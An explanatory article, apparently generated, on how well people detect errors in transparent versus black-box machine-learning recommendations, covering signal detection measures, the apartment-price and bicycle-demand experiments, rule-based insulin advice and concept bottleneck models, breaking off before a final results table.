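# Human detection of errors in transparent and black-box machine-learning recommendations

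## What it means to catch a model's mistake, and how it is measured

In human review of machine-learning recommendations, a computer model proposes a decision and a person checks it before it takes effect. Machine-learning models learn from past cases instead of following instructions a programmer wrote in full, so nobody can be sure in advance which of their recommendations will be wrong. Organisations use automated systems for benefit claims, diagnoses, recruitment and credit, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions.

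A bank's loan officer is reviewing an applicant who takes home €2,500 a month, pays €1,150 a month on existing debts and started a new job three months ago. The bank's model recommends refusing the loan. The officer has a few minutes to decide whether to follow the recommendation or reject it. She knows that some of the recommendations she sees in a week are wrong, but not which ones. Would she catch more of the wrong ones if the bank showed her how the model reaches its output?

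The argument for showing reviewers a model's logic is that they can then find the step where it goes wrong. A reviewer who sees only "refuse" has to redo the whole assessment and compare the results. For this reason, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that automated systems give a clear rationale for each decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, says that transparency may be a prerequisite for such oversight.

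One argument against showing the officer a model's logic is that it takes time to read, and the officer reads it instead of looking at the applicant. The reasons for a recommendation can also persuade the officer to believe it. In the same paper, the EDPS warns that coherent explanations can produce false confidence, and that they tend to clarify routine behaviour when oversight matters most in unusual cases. In two of the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at correcting its mistakes on unusual examples, although a third experiment did not repeat the result.

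European lawmakers have already chosen to rely on human reviewers. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse it in any particular case. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty, partly because technical standards were late. The high-risk obligations will become enforceable on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) sets out. Creditworthiness assessment falls under the earlier date, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

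### One loan decision in four forms

Suppose the applicant had worked for the same firm as a contractor for four years before it hired her, and would repay the loan. Her recorded three months in the job are accurate but misleading, and the recommendation to refuse is wrong. How easily the officer can discover this depends on what the bank shows on the officer's screen.

The user of a *black box* sees the recommendation but not how the model reached it. A loan officer, for example, reads "refuse", perhaps with a probability of default beside it, and has to assess the applicant from scratch.

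A *transparent model* shows the user all the rules, weights or curves that produce its output. Here it might be a points card: 3 points for less than six months in the current job, 2 points for debt repayments above 40% of income, 1 point for a missed payment in the past two years, and refusal at 5 points or more. The applicant has 5 points, 3 for her job and 2 because her repayments are 46% of her income. The officer can see this, strike out the 3 points for the job, and find that the score drops to 2.

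*Rule-based advice* comes from readable if-then rules, whether people wrote the rules or a program learned them. The bank's rule might be "if the applicant has less than six months in the current job and repayments exceed 40% of income, refuse." The officer would find the faulty condition about as quickly as on the points card. If the bank doesn't let her read the rules, however, the model is a black box to her. Hand-written rules do not necessarily perform worse than learned models. Papotti, Ponta and colleagues (2026), in *Is common sense all you need?*, compared rules from security experts with machine-learning models at finding the code change that repairs a known software flaw, and found that they performed about equally well.

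A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's output produced afterwards by a second method. This method might vary the applicant's details, record how the output changes, and display "main reason: high debt repayments". The officer checks the repayments, finds the figure correct and refuses the loan. But the explanation may misdescribe the model. If the output actually depended mainly on the applicant's three months in the job, the officer has used her few minutes to check the wrong figure.

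The example favors transparency because the mistake is in a condition that the officer can see and has reason to doubt. Doubting it takes *domain expertise*, which is knowledge of the task (here, lending) rather than of machine learning. If a clerk had instead mistyped the applicant's income, the points would still add up, and the officer would find the mistake only by asking for a payslip. The time and effort needed to check whether a recommendation is right is its *verification cost*. Seeing the model's logic makes checking easier when a rule is wrong but helps very little when the data is wrong, so the arguments for and against transparency could each be correct about different mistakes.

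### Detection, override and final accuracy

*Error detection* is recognising that a particular recommendation is wrong. *Override* is deciding against the recommendation. Gaube and colleagues use "error detection" for both, but they also separate monitoring from intervening, and note that a person needs understanding to see that action is needed and control to take it.

Detecting a mistake and overriding a recommendation can each happen without the other. An officer who distrusts every refusal of a young applicant will override some wrong recommendations without detecting a mistake. An officer who has spotted a mistake may let it stand because overriding it would get her into trouble. According to the EDPS, advisers at Poland's public employment services had formal authority between 2014 and 2019 to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or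 forbade them from doing so.

Knowing that a system makes mistakes is different from detecting a particular one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, published in April 2026, 93% of participants who were warned about errors and 81.6% of those who were not said at the end of the task that they had noticed some. Because these answers concern the AI's results as a whole, they cannot show which recommendation a participant recognised as wrong, or whether she recognised it in time to reject it.

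*Overreliance* means following a wrong recommendation. A commonly suspected cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to use an automated cue instead of searching for evidence oneself. Experimenters can count cases of overreliance, but the count alone doesn't show that automation bias caused them. A loan officer could search diligently, find no evidence against the recommendation and still follow the wrong advice.

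Final accuracy, the share of people's final decisions that are correct, can rise even if nobody catches any of the model's mistakes. A weak reviewer who is given a good model will do better simply by agreeing with it. An experiment that reports only final accuracy therefore doesn't show whether anyone was checking the model's recommendations.

### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

The *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct recommendations that she rejects. Neither rate alone shows how well a reviewer detects errors, since one who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%.

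Signal detection theory offers a way to combine them. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes it as a framework for decisions that rest on noisy evidence, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for wrong or unfair outputs. Imagine that every recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong ones arouse more on average, but the amounts vary and the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer settles on a threshold and rejects whatever exceeds it. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and so measures how well she tells wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

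d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. When c is calculated for "reject" responses, a positive value means the reviewer rejects only when she is very suspicious, and a negative value means she rejects readily.

Suppose that two officers each review the same 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

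| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 15 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 180) | 18 | 34 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 18.9% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Right final decisions (of 200) | 174 | 161 |

For A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, and the difference gives the d′ in the table. B catches three more mistakes, but she does it by being more suspicious of everything, and her ability to tell wrong from right is almost the same as A's. If A had worked with a black box and B with a transparent model, an experimenter who reported only hit rates would credit transparency with a gain of 15 percentage points. (A gap of three catches in 20 could easily be chance as well.)

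The bottom row assumes that the choice is between approving and refusing, so rejecting a recommendation reverses it. Without a reviewer, the model would have made 180 right decisions. Both officers catch most of the model's mistakes but make the overall result worse, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one and even a modest false-alarm rate reverses many of them. A corrects 12 decisions and spoils 18, so A's review is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation does more than one and a half times as much harm as reversing a correct one. Replacing A with B adds 3 corrections and 16 spoiled decisions, which is worthwhile only if it does more than about five times as much harm.

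Percent correct can mislead in the same way when the two kinds of case are equally common. Wixted gives the example of two people who score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test although both have a d′ of 2.0. They differ only in how readily they answer "yes".

A hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of zero has no z value, so researchers adjust it, for instance by counting 25 catches out of 25 as 24.5. They often have to do this when a study includes only a handful of wrong recommendations. The formulas also assume two bell curves of equal width, but real data often don't fit that assumption. The sign of c depends on what the researchers call a hit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 experiment on how much of an automated adviser's reasoning to display, a hit is agreeing with a correct recommendation, so a negative c means a leaning towards agreement. Defining a hit as catching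 a wrong recommendation would reverse the sign of c and leave d′ unchanged.

### Groups without advice, and errors put in on purpose

In a *no-support condition*, a group does the task without any recommendations. This group cannot have a hit rate in the sense above, because it has no advice to reject, but it provides a baseline. Without one, people may appear to have been misled by incorrect advice when the cases were just hard. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants who received no recommendations did about equally well on the questions where others received correct advice and on those where others received incorrect advice, so the incorrect advice lowered the scores of the people who received it.

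A study also needs a group that works without AI, because a transparent model might beat a black box while both leave people worse off than they would be alone. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) included such a group alongside one using a black box and one using an explained model. Readable logic may not improve on this baseline. When Papotti and colleagues asked 90 master's students to pick the security fix from a list of ten candidate code changes, seeing which rules had put a candidate on the list did not seem to help them, compared with a control group that had no support.

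Comparing people who have AI help with an unaided group can show a change that accuracy doesn't measure. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI help. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But the three groups that received a recommendation needed less evidence than the unaided group to declare a theme present, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34. The fourth group, which could explore the evidence but received no recommendation, stayed close to the unaided one. In this study, c describes readiness to see a theme, not readiness to reject advice.

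All these calculations require the experimenter to know which recommendations are wrong. In real lending, this becomes known only years later, and never for a refused applicant. Researchers therefore often use *injected errors*, which are wrong recommendations inserted on purpose. This also lets them control how often errors occur and where. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, from 2024, used mock model outputs in a visual search for a letter among similar letters. It found that boxes marking the supposed target improved performance on trials that contained a target, even when the boxes were right only half the time.

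When researchers invent the errors, their frequency and kind are unnatural. Benk and Miller set their AI's accuracy at 70%. A reviewer who sees three wrong recommendations in ten has good reason to stay alert, but one who sees only one in a hundred may stop looking. An invented mistake can also be cruder than a model's own, or fall on an easy case, whereas real models may fail on the unusual cases that people find difficult too.

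Errors are also harder to plant in a transparent model, because the working it shows determines its output. If an experimenter changes "approve" to "refuse" but leaves the points card as it was, a participant can find the error by adding up the points. That is much easier than recognizing a bad judgment about a borrower. To test the harder skill, the researcher has to build the mistake into the model's rules or choose cases that an unaltered model gets wrong.

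## Apartment prices and bicycle demand: the same model shown openly or hidden

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and four colleagues at Microsoft Research left their model unaltered and looked for cases it got wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, first circulated in 2018 and published in 2021, describes four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The researchers preregistered each one, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The participants were laypeople from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, and nearly all had a model's estimate to help.

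The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants had a version that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the square footage. Others had one that used eight: those two plus bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and to a school. About half the users of each version could see the weights (the transparent model), and the rest could not (the black box).

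In practice, a transparent model and a black box usually differ in accuracy too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of transparency. The researchers avoided this problem by fitting the two versions so that both gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for every ordinary apartment in the test. They also showed everyone all eight facts about each apartment, even people whose model used only two, so only the description of the model differed between the groups.

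### One apartment worked through the weights

People with the transparent two-fact version could read this formula off the screen:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One real apartment had one bedroom, one bathroom and 750 square feet. The formula gives $350,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $840,000, and the apartment sold for $849,000. Another apartment had the same square footage and number of bedrooms, but two bathrooms. The extra bathroom adds $350,000, so the formula gives $1,190,000. That apartment sold for $649,000, so the model's price was 83% too high.

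The mistake comes from the bathroom weight. Second bathrooms presumably tend to come with large, expensive homes, but the regression adds the same $350,000 for every bathroom in any apartment. It cannot account for the fact that a second bathroom in a small one-bedroom apartment mostly takes up living space.

The researchers could not find a more extreme case in their data, so they invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. The invented apartment has no true price, but the price of the real one with two bathrooms suggests that $1.5 million is far too much.

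Participants in every group could notice the problem, because they could all see that the apartment had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which is odd. Those who saw the weights could also find the cause: the bathrooms add more to the price than the floor space does, and removing two of them lowers it to $816,000. These are close to the best conditions for transparency to help, because only one of the two weights is faulty and the correction takes a single subtraction.

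### Simulating, following and correcting the model

The experiment with New York prices had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom had no model to help them. Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned the real price after each. They then saw twelve new apartments. For each one, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The two apartments with too many bathrooms always came last, because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

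The table gives average results for the ten ordinary apartments.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, two facts | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Transparent, eight facts | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two facts | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight facts | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
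| No support | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights were much better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw eight weights were the worst, even worse than those who saw none.

The researchers had expected people to follow the transparent two-fact model more closely than the eight-fact black box on ordinary apartments, where following the model was a good idea, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.5). Having any model helped participants a great deal, though they would have done better still by copying its predictions. Compared with the sale prices in the paper's appendix, the two-fact formula's predictions for these ten apartments are off by less than $180,000 on average.

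The four groups' average estimates for the invented apartment ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people with a black box (p = 0.003). The researchers had preregistered this hypothesis without a direction, though they suspected that showing the weights would help.

The evidence from the real apartment with two bathrooms is less clear. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but the estimates of people with transparent models were further from the true price (p < 0.001). People with a model priced this apartment less accurately than the no-support group, although having the model helped people price ordinary apartments.

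If black-box users had simply disagreed with the model more about every apartment, they would have seemed good at detecting its error on the overpriced one. The table rules this out fairly well, because on ordinary apartments they stayed slightly closer to the model than people who saw the weights did. Their larger correction on the invented apartment was therefore selective.

Most Americans don't know New York apartment prices, so participants may have been unable to tell when a price was absurd. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided all prices by ten, which brought them near the US median. The results were almost the same. Participants who could see the model's two weights were again the best at guessing its output, but did not follow it more closely. On the invented apartment, people with transparent models again corrected the model less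 (p < 0.001).

### When people estimated before they met the model

The researchers then recruited 1,000 people for a version with a different order. Participants first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments alone, before hearing that a model existed. Only afterwards did they see the model and its predictions, next to their own earlier estimates, and revise. This allowed the researchers to calculate the *weight of advice*:

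weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − initial estimate|

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the model, 0.5 that she moved halfway from her own prediction to the model's, and 1 that she adopted the model's prediction. Unlike the simple distance between the person's prediction and the model's, this measure does not count someone who already agreed with the model as having followed it.

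The average weight given to the model's predictions was 0.64 for both transparent versions, 0.55 for the two-fact black box and 0.60 for the eight-fact one. The preregistered comparison, between the transparent two-fact version and the eight-fact black box, was not significant (p = 0.2). However, a table in the appendix compares both transparent groups with both black-box groups, and there the transparent models got more weight (p = 0.001). Another group saw the eight-fact black box labelled "Human Expert" and followed it no more closely than the others followed the same predictions from a "Model".

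In this experiment, seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting the two overpriced apartments, but it did not make them better. The transparent and black-box groups did not differ significantly on either apartment (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85).

The researchers collected all the initial estimates before showing anyone the model because of a problem in a small trial run. In that trial, participants gave an initial estimate for each apartment, saw the model, and revised their estimate before moving to the next one. Those who could see the model's two weights soon gave initial estimates closer to its predictions than other participants did, although they had not yet seen the prediction for that apartment. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the weights and begun to apply them on their own. If so, a transparent model can weaken the independent judgment a reviewer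 would use to check it. However, this was a side finding from a small sample, and the researchers treated it as a problem to design around.

### Testing information overload

The researchers proposed that people were worse at catching the model's mistakes when shown more information about it because of *information overload*, by which they mean a crowded display rather than strained memory. A person looking at weights, multiplications and subtotals may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. People who had priced the apartments before seeing the model had already looked at them without this distraction.

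They also suspected *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the versions with New York and scaled-down prices, participants gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of what the model would predict. People who could see the weights guessed the model's prediction well, so their guess was high when the model overpriced an apartment. People with a black box often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guess was lower.

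The last experiment, with 800 people, separated these ideas. The researchers dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. They kept only the two-fact model. Half the participants saw a message on the unusual apartments that pointed them out as possible outliers. There were now two such apartments, the invented one from before and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. These are the average estimates, in millions of dollars:

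| Apartment | Formula | Transparent, no message | Black box, no message | Transparent, message | Black box, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Without the message, black-box users lowered the model's price by about twice as much as people who saw the weights (p < 0.001 for both apartments). Nobody had guessed the model's prediction beforehand, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain this difference. With the message, both groups corrected more, and the difference between them was no longer significant (p = 0.996 and p = 0.10).

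Information overload would produce this result, but so would other causes. For example, if the visible arithmetic had persuaded people that the price was well founded, a message calling the apartment a possible outlier would have weakened that belief and also closed the gap. The experiment makes it likely that people with the transparent model had either failed to notice the odd layout or not taken it seriously. It doesn't show which, because the researchers did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud.

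The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of facts on how far people corrected the unusual prices, so they used only the two-fact version in the last experiment. Overload doesn't explain this result well. If clutter hides the bathrooms, eight visible weights should hide them better than two, and two weights and a subtraction are not much to take in. People who saw eight weights did make the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments, but the difference was small, at most about $16,000 on an average price of $1.2 million.

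Showing the model openly did harm in three of the four experiments. The harm disappeared only when people had priced every apartment beforehand or received a message pointing out the unusual ones. None of the four experiments showed the hoped-for benefit.

Even the best groups corrected rather little. With the message, the average estimate for the 726-square-foot apartment was still $1.27 million, about twice what the real one-bedroom with two bathrooms sold for. These experiments measure the size of corrections, so a strict hit rate cannot be determined from them. Everyone might have lowered the price slightly, or a minority might have rejected it outright while the rest followed the model.

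The setting also limits the result. Participants received a flat payment of between $1.00 and $2.50, regardless of their accuracy. They saw at most two unusual apartments that the model priced badly, and each time it overpriced them because of their bathrooms. A reviewer who is accountable for her decisions and sees hundreds of cases might learn to make better use of the weights.

### Later studies of grades and bicycles

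In *Are you sure?* (2020), Burkart, Robert and Huber compared a readable regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is too complicated to read. They asked 80 people on Mechanical Turk to predict the final grades, from 0 to 20, of five Portuguese secondary-school students, using facts such as study time and absences. Each person made a prediction, received a model's advice and could then revise the prediction. Unlike participants in the apartment study, they earned more for accurate answers.

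One group of 20 had the regression and could see which facts raised or lowered the grade. Another had the forest as a black box. The other two groups had the forest with a post-hoc explanation, either of the individual prediction or of three representative students. The researchers told participants their model's average error, which was 4.64 points for the regression and 2.90 for the forest.

People gave the regression a weight of advice of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for the forest without an explanation and about 0.55 for the forest with either explanation. They relied more on the readable model than on the more accurate black box, although no participant saw both models and could compare them. Their final predictions were less accurate as a result, with an error of 5.12 points for people who had the regression, 4.51 for those who had the forest without an explanation, and 3.70 or 3.93 for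 those who had the forest with one.

Burkart and colleagues conclude that people did not use the readable model more than the black box. Their figures support this for the forest with explanations, but not for the one without. The figures are also less reliable than they look. The difference between 0.59 and 0.42 is about 0.4 standard deviations, which would not normally be significant with 20 people in each group. The tests seem to have treated each group's 100 predictions as independent, even though each person made five.

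The larger difficulty for error detection is that the two models differed in accuracy as well as readability. A weaker model makes more predictions that need correcting, and the researchers neither planted errors nor checked whether people revised less when the advice was bad. The study shows that people can rely more on readable advice than on a bare black box, but not whether they were right to do so in each case.

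In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) returned to showing the same model openly or hidden. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the time, the type of day and the weather. The model was a generalized additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the values. It can therefore show, for instance, that warmer weather increases rentals only up to a point. Participants knew that the model's average error was about 80 bicycles. Those with the transparent version saw its six curves once, before they started.

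Before making their 20 predictions, most participants had to choose whether to use the model. Seeing the curves hardly affected the choice: 63.9% of those who had seen them accepted the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not (p = 0.72). Being allowed to adjust the model's predictions had a much larger effect. Of the people who could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% accepted the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not change the predictions.

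The average error was 108.75 bicycles with the transparent model and 115.90 with the black box, a difference that was not significant. Transparent groups did slightly better under all three sets of adjustment rules, so a small benefit may exist. Based on the published averages and spreads, transparency could plausibly have reduced the average error by as much as about 19 bicycles or increased it by as much as 4. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they saw.

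This is weak evidence about catching mistakes, because the averages include people who turned the model down and never saw its predictions. The people who saw every prediction and could change it freely were closest to a reviewer's position. Their average error was 96.6 bicycles with the curves and 102.7 without, again a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are well above the model's own error of 80, so on average people's changes made the predictions worse.

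However, 68 of the 280 participants made smaller errors than the model, and 67 of these had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that access lets people identify and correct the model's shortcomings. It could also be partly luck, since anyone who stays close to a good model and changes a few predictions at random will sometimes do better than the model.

The bicycle study did not find the harm that showing people the model caused in the apartment experiments, but it didn't test for it either. It had no equivalent of the three-bathroom apartment, and the curves were no longer on the screen to distract participants. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that showing people the model makes little difference on ordinary cases.

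### One wrong price, or a whole class of them

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues explain in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that they could easily see from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms when everything else stayed the same. They used this weakness to invent their unusual apartments, although the same weights seem to have hindered their participants.

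The participants and the researchers had different tasks. Each participant judged whether the model's price for a particular apartment was wrong. This is *case-level detection*, and hit rates and false-alarm rates measure it. The researchers asked which kinds of apartment the model would misprice, which is *model-level detection*. A fair test of this would have people describe a region where the model is weak, such as "small apartments with several bathrooms", and then measure the model's errors there against real prices.

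A person can notice a wrong recommendation without recognizing the flaw in the model behind it, or know about the flaw and still miss a wrong recommendation. Someone who finds $1.5 million absurd for 726 square feet may reject the price without suspecting that the model overprices every apartment of that kind. A bank analyst may know that the bank's credit scorecard is too harsh on people who have just changed jobs, and still approve the next such refusal when busy. Readable weights are useful to the analyst, who can check what would happen if one fact changed and the others did not. A reviewer with a single file has less reason to check this. Rule-based advice might suit that reviewer better than weights, since a condition either fits the applicant or doesn't, but this would need separate experiments.

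Anyone who has a black box's past predictions and the true outcomes can sort the errors and see where they cluster, without reading the model's weights. An open model also lets people find a weakness before any such case has turned up. This is how the researchers chose the apartment with three bathrooms, even though their data contained no apartment like it.

The researchers knew where the model was weak, and used the outlier message to tell participants when they had reached an apartment it priced badly. They suggest that in practice a second model could flag unusual inputs automatically. Such a tool is likely to be less reliable than their message, which marked only two apartments, both of which the model overpriced. A real tool would also flag unusual apartments that the model prices well, and reviewers might learn to ignore it.

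Inspecting the formula would not reveal other mistakes. One of the ten "ordinary" test apartments had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet. The formula gives $1,970,000, but the apartment sold for $2,530,000. This $560,000 error is larger than the one on the real apartment with the extra bathroom. But the layout is not unusual and neither weight looks wrong for it, so seeing the formula gave participants no additional reason to doubt the price.

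## Insulin doses and other tests of readable logic

A direct test of whether readable rules help people catch mistakes would give experts and non-experts the same task, with some injected errors. Participants would work alone, with a black box, or with rule-based advice. Such experiments are rare, and the closest ones each lack part of this design.

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) compared incorrect advice with no advice and sorted participants into five groups by their knowledge of mathematics and machine learning. All five groups tended to follow incorrect recommendations. The group that knew most about both subjects did better on these questions than every other group except the one that also knew a lot of mathematics but less about machine learning. Some people evidently resist wrong advice better than others, but the experiment did not sort participants by domain expertise.

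### Finding a security fix with the rules on screen

Papotti and colleagues studied rules from Prospector, a tool that the software company SAP began developing to help analysts find the code change that fixed a known security flaw. Prospector checks each change against 16 rules and adds up the points. For example, a change earns 64 points if its description contains the flaw's official ID number and 4 if it contains a general security word. The analyst then reviews the highest-scoring changes.

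In 2023 and 2024, the researchers gave master's students six flaws each, with ten candidate changes per flaw. For two flaws, the students saw the changes in date order, along with the rules each change had matched. For another two, they saw the changes in order of score, without the rules. For the last two, they had neither the rules nor the score order. They found the right change in 40.5% of attempts with the rules, 36.1% with the score order and 39.9% with neither (p = 0.75).

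Even without either kind of help, the students chose from ten changes that the tool had picked, so this was not a true no-support condition. The study also had no machine-learning model to compare the rules with. The researchers injected no errors, but for two of the six flaws the tool left the right change off the list, a failure that comes close to a wrong recommendation. The published totals don't show how often students noticed that the right change was missing.

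Papotti and colleagues also watched seven security specialists think aloud while they worked through eight flaws. When the specialists treated a matching rule as strong evidence, they tended to be confident in their choice (a correlation of 0.71) and rarely needed extra time. The researchers deliberately included one flaw for which the tool's best rule matched the wrong change. The published correlations concern confidence and time, so it is unclear whether that rule misled the specialists. If a matching rule makes people confident even when it is wrong, they will also make mistakes faster.

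### Rules and examples for insulin advice

People with diabetes often decide for themselves how much insulin to inject, and a program could advise them. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of explaining such advice in *Evaluating XAI*. A rule-based explanation gives the condition, such as planned exercise above some limit, that led the program to advise one dose instead of another. An example-based explanation describes a similar situation and the dose that suited it. Another group received the advice with no explanation.

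The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation did. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, seeing the model's two weights helped people predict its price but didn't help them correct it.

van der Waa and colleagues suggest that their explanations helped so little because each one covered only a single decision and left out the underlying reasons. Someone who reads that she should inject less because she plans to exercise for more than an hour learns where the limit is. She doesn't learn why it is an hour, or what else the program takes into account. This is less than a transparent model would show her, so the experiment is a test of rule-based explanations and not of rule-based advice with all its rules on view.

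### Four faults in one short rule

Suppose a diabetes app shows its whole rule: "If glucose before a meal is above 10 mmol/L, inject 2 units more than usual." (Many countries measure glucose, or blood sugar, in mmol/L.) The usual dose covers the meal, and each extra unit lowers glucose by about 2 mmol/L in most people. A patient at 11 would therefore end up at 7, which is fine. Below about 4, she could become confused or lose consciousness. The numbers are simplified, but they are enough to illustrate four ways the advice can go wrong.

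| Fault | What happens | Glucose after the 2 extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The meter reads 11 because she has fruit juice on her finger. Her true level is 7. | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Wrong threshold | A programmer typed 7 instead of 10, and her level is 7.5. | 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 |
| Missing condition | Her level is 11, but insulin she injected an hour ago will lower it by another 4. | 11 − 4 − 4 = 3 |
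| Right in general, wrong for her | Her level is 11, but each unit lowers her glucose by 4 instead of 2. | 11 − 8 = 3 |

The wrong threshold is the only one of these mistakes written in the rule, but a reader must know that 7 is not a high level before a meal to spot it. A reader who knows this might become suspicious of black-box advice to inject more at 7.5, too. Reading the rule also shows her the cause and lets her work out that the app will give bad advice to everyone whose level is between 7 and 10.

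With the juice on her finger, the rule is correct and the app has applied it correctly, so the patient cannot find the mistake by reading the rule. But she can see that glucose is the only input, so she can check it by washing her hands and measuring again. If a black box had used twenty inputs, she wouldn't know which of them to doubt. The readable rule makes the recommendation easier to verify, but nothing in it shows her that something is wrong.

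The missing condition is harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The patient has to remember that earlier insulin may still be working and then notice that the rule omits it. She could do this with a one-line rule, but with forty rules she couldn't be sure that the condition wasn't in another one.

Nothing in the rule would help her if she is unusually sensitive to insulin. She or her doctor would have to know that from her past readings. The rule works for most people, and keeping it simple may have been right. But in this case reading it could even do harm, because she would find a sensible threshold and dose and might check no further.

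A doctor is more likely than a patient to question the threshold or notice the missing condition, but only the patient knows that she has just peeled an orange. Readable rules would probably help experts a lot in an experiment where every error was a wrong threshold, but they might not help at all if every error was a wrong input, unless participants could repeat the measurement.

### More rules to check

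A longer set of rules takes more time to read, and its rules can combine in ways that are hard to foresee. Papotti and colleagues write that Prospector's weights keep several weak rules from outweighing a strong one, which they define as a rule worth at least 32 points. But the paper lists eleven weaker rules, worth 8, 4 or 2 points each, that add up to 50 points. A change that matched enough of them would score higher than one that matched only a single 32-point rule. Anyone can find this problem by adding up the points, but not by reading the rules one at a time, because each looks reasonable.

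Papotti and colleagues cite earlier work on automated program repair as evidence that developers can manage only a handful of rules. In the apartment experiments, extra weights likewise made the model harder to predict, but did not strongly affect how much people corrected its absurd prices.

Shortening the list of rules may not solve the problem. Adding a condition about earlier insulin would fix one fault in the diabetes app's rule, making it wrong less often, but would give the patient more to read and check. A fair experiment on rule length would therefore have to vary the number of rules people see while keeping the advice the same.

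### Models that decide through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* is another way to limit what the user has to read. First, a neural network detects a few named features, or concepts, such as a striped chest in a photo of a bird. Then a simple formula turns the concepts into an answer. The user can see which concepts the network detected and how the formula uses them, but not how the network detected them.

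Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, came close to making the missing three-way comparison. They assigned laypeople in the UK to one of four groups. The first group worked alone. The second saw only the model's answer, so the model was a black box to them. The third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could click on a concept to change it and see whether the answer changed.

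In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure and a request to reply. In the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species was in a photo. Everyone saw ten items, and the model was right about eight and wrong about two. Both errors were the model's own, not injected. The researchers deliberately showed a higher share of errors for the emails than the model normally made, since it was right about 92.3% of emails in testing. Participants got no feedback, but the five most accurate in each condition won £5.

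The table shows how often people gave the correct answer. Both tasks had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly when the model was wrong had rejected its recommendation. The last column is therefore a hit rate for the groups with a model.

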